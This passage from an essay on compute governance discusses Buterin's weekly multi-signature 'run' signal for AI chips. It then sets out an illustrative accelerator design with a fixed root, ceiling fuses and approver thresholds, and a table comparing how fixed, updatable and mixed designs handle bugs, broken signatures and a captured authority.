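An authority that can send only a few kinds of message has fewer ways to abuse its power. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) describes an extreme case in which the authority can only send "run" or stay silent. Buterin prefers making people legally liable for the harm their AI systems do. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare for a dangerous advance.

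Buterin proposes that industrial AI hardware contain a trusted chip that needs three signatures every week, one from each of three international bodies. At least one of the bodies should have no military ties. The signatures would not be specific to any device, so the same ones would work on every machine in the world, and if the bodies stopped signing, all of this hardware would stop. Buterin argues that this makes it hard to exempt anyone, including armed forces, and that the chore of getting new signatures every week would discourage governments from extending the scheme to home computers.

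The signatures apply equally to everyone only if everyone can get them. During a pause, the three bodies could secretly sign a permission and give it to one country's military. Buterin mentions an optional safeguard in which the device also requires cryptographic proof that the signatures are on a public blockchain. This proof should probably be compulsory, because a secret exemption would be easy without it.

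Leaving out device names also makes it harder to stop an owner from reusing old permissions. Petrie's licences prevent this with a random number from the chip. A signature for all devices can't contain that number, so the chip needs a reliable clock to tell which week it is. A counter of running time wouldn't be enough, because an owner could save up signatures and use them during a pause.

Requiring all three signatures also risks accidental shutdowns. If each body had a 0.1% chance of failing to sign in any given week, the chance of at least one missed week in a year would be about 14%. The bodies could sign a few weeks ahead, but a pause would then take a few weeks to start. Buterin regards the scheme as a stopgap, because he expects whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

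Letting an updater change a number within fixed limits gives it more choice than letting it send only a stop signal, and much less than letting it install a new program. The limits, both on the number's value and on how fast it can change, belong in the fixed root. Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange, caps its own share of trading fees at 50% to protect users from whoever runs the service. It also prevents one setting that affects prices from more than doubling or halving in a day. If a chip's compute cap could at most double each month, raising it tenfold would take four monthly steps.

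When an authority can write whole rulesets, it is much harder to make sure the rules treat everyone alike. The root could accept only updates that are identical for all devices, and hide each chip's serial number and location from the rules. But an identical ruleset can still favour some owners. For example, it might allow unlimited training to anyone who enters a secret password that only the authority's friends know. Publishing every ruleset would let outsiders notice the password test.

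Equal treatment also limits enforcement, because an authority that could send only uniform messages could not switch off smuggled chips or refuse a licence to a developer who had broken the law. Petrie and colleagues point out that targeted measures are useful because the device itself cannot detect some misconduct.

### An illustrative design for an AI accelerator

The following AI chip design, with example numbers, illustrates how these ideas could be combined. It has five approvers and initially caps each training run at 10^26 operations.

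| Layer | What it contains | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed root | The ceiling, the baseline, a crude counter and the tests for updates | Nobody |
| Ceiling fuses | Seven antifuses, each of which halves the ceiling | Four approvers, once every eight months, in one direction only |
| Checker and ruleset | The precise FLOP counter, the capability tests and the definition of a training run | Four approvers |
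| Working cap | 10^26 operations at first | Three approvers to lower it, four to raise it |
| Weekly signal | "Run", plus the oldest version of the rules that may still run | Three approvers |
| List of approvers | Their names and public keys | Four approvers, after 30 days |

The ceiling is 6 × 10^27 on the crude counter, a count that ordinary training would reach after about 10^27 real operations. The baseline allows any computation on up to 64 chips, and a device returns to it if the weekly signal doesn't arrive. Restrictions that the authority adds on top of the existing rules take effect at once, while all other rule changes take effect after 30 days. Every device receives the same weekly signal and the same rulesets. Each signature must be valid under two quantum-resistant algorithms that rely on different mathematics.

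The root also contains the three-month blockchain rule for large incoming files, so that a captured authority can't let developers exceed the ceiling by reloading partly trained models. If the blockchain failed, large training runs would have to stop.

Two simpler devices are useful comparisons for the mixed design. The fully fixed device stores a 10^26 cap and its checker in read-only memory and accepts no updates or licences. The freely updatable device has the same approvers and weekly signal as the mixed design, but it has no ceiling or baseline, and four approvers can change anything immediately. The comparison assumes that engineers need 14 days to write any repair.

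| Event | Fully fixed | Freely updatable | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lax rule:** the counter misses 8-bit operations | The loophole lasts until new chips displace the old ones, 3.7 to 7.9 years | Closed on every device within 21 days | Closed within 21 days, and the crude counter still applies in the meantime |
| **Over-strict rule:** the counter counts everything twice | Owners lose half their allowance for good | Corrected after 14 days | Corrected after 44 days |
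| **Checker bug:** the checker accepts false proofs | Anyone who finds it can use it for the life of the chip | Repaired within 21 days, with no limit on runs until then | Repaired within 21 days, with runs limited by the ceiling until then |
| **Broken signature scheme** | The rules stay the same, but forged receipts can hide most of a training run | A forger can install any rules | One broken algorithm does no immediate harm, but two give a forger the authority's powers and a way past the ceiling |
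| **Captured authority** | There is no authority to capture | The attacker can free its own chips and shut down everyone else's | The attacker can raise the cap to the ceiling after 30 days, or cut everyone to the baseline within a week |

The mixed design does best in the first and third events, because it can be repaired and has a second line of defence until the repair arrives. It is slower than the freely updatable device at correcting over-strict rules, because it has to wait 30 days to loosen them. It is clearly worse than the fully fixed device if someone captures the authority. An attacker with four keys could also replace the list of approvers and keep control for the life of the chip. Even then, every owner would still have 64 working chips per cluster, and the attacker's friends would have about ten times the original cap for ordinary training, or up to 60 times for very efficient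 8-bit work.

These results assume that the root has no flaws. It does far more than a minimal root, which holds keys and tests signatures. It has to measure clusters, count chip time, combine the counts from many chips, check two kinds of signature and read a blockchain, and nobody could correct a mistake in any of these functions.

A manufacturer could therefore make more of the design permanent with each generation of chips. The first generation would keep the ceiling and baseline in updatable firmware, with only the signature test and rollback protection in the root. Its owners would have weaker protection against capture, but engineers could find and correct mistakes in the limits while the chips were in use. Limits that survived several years of deliberate attack could go into the next generation's read-only memory.
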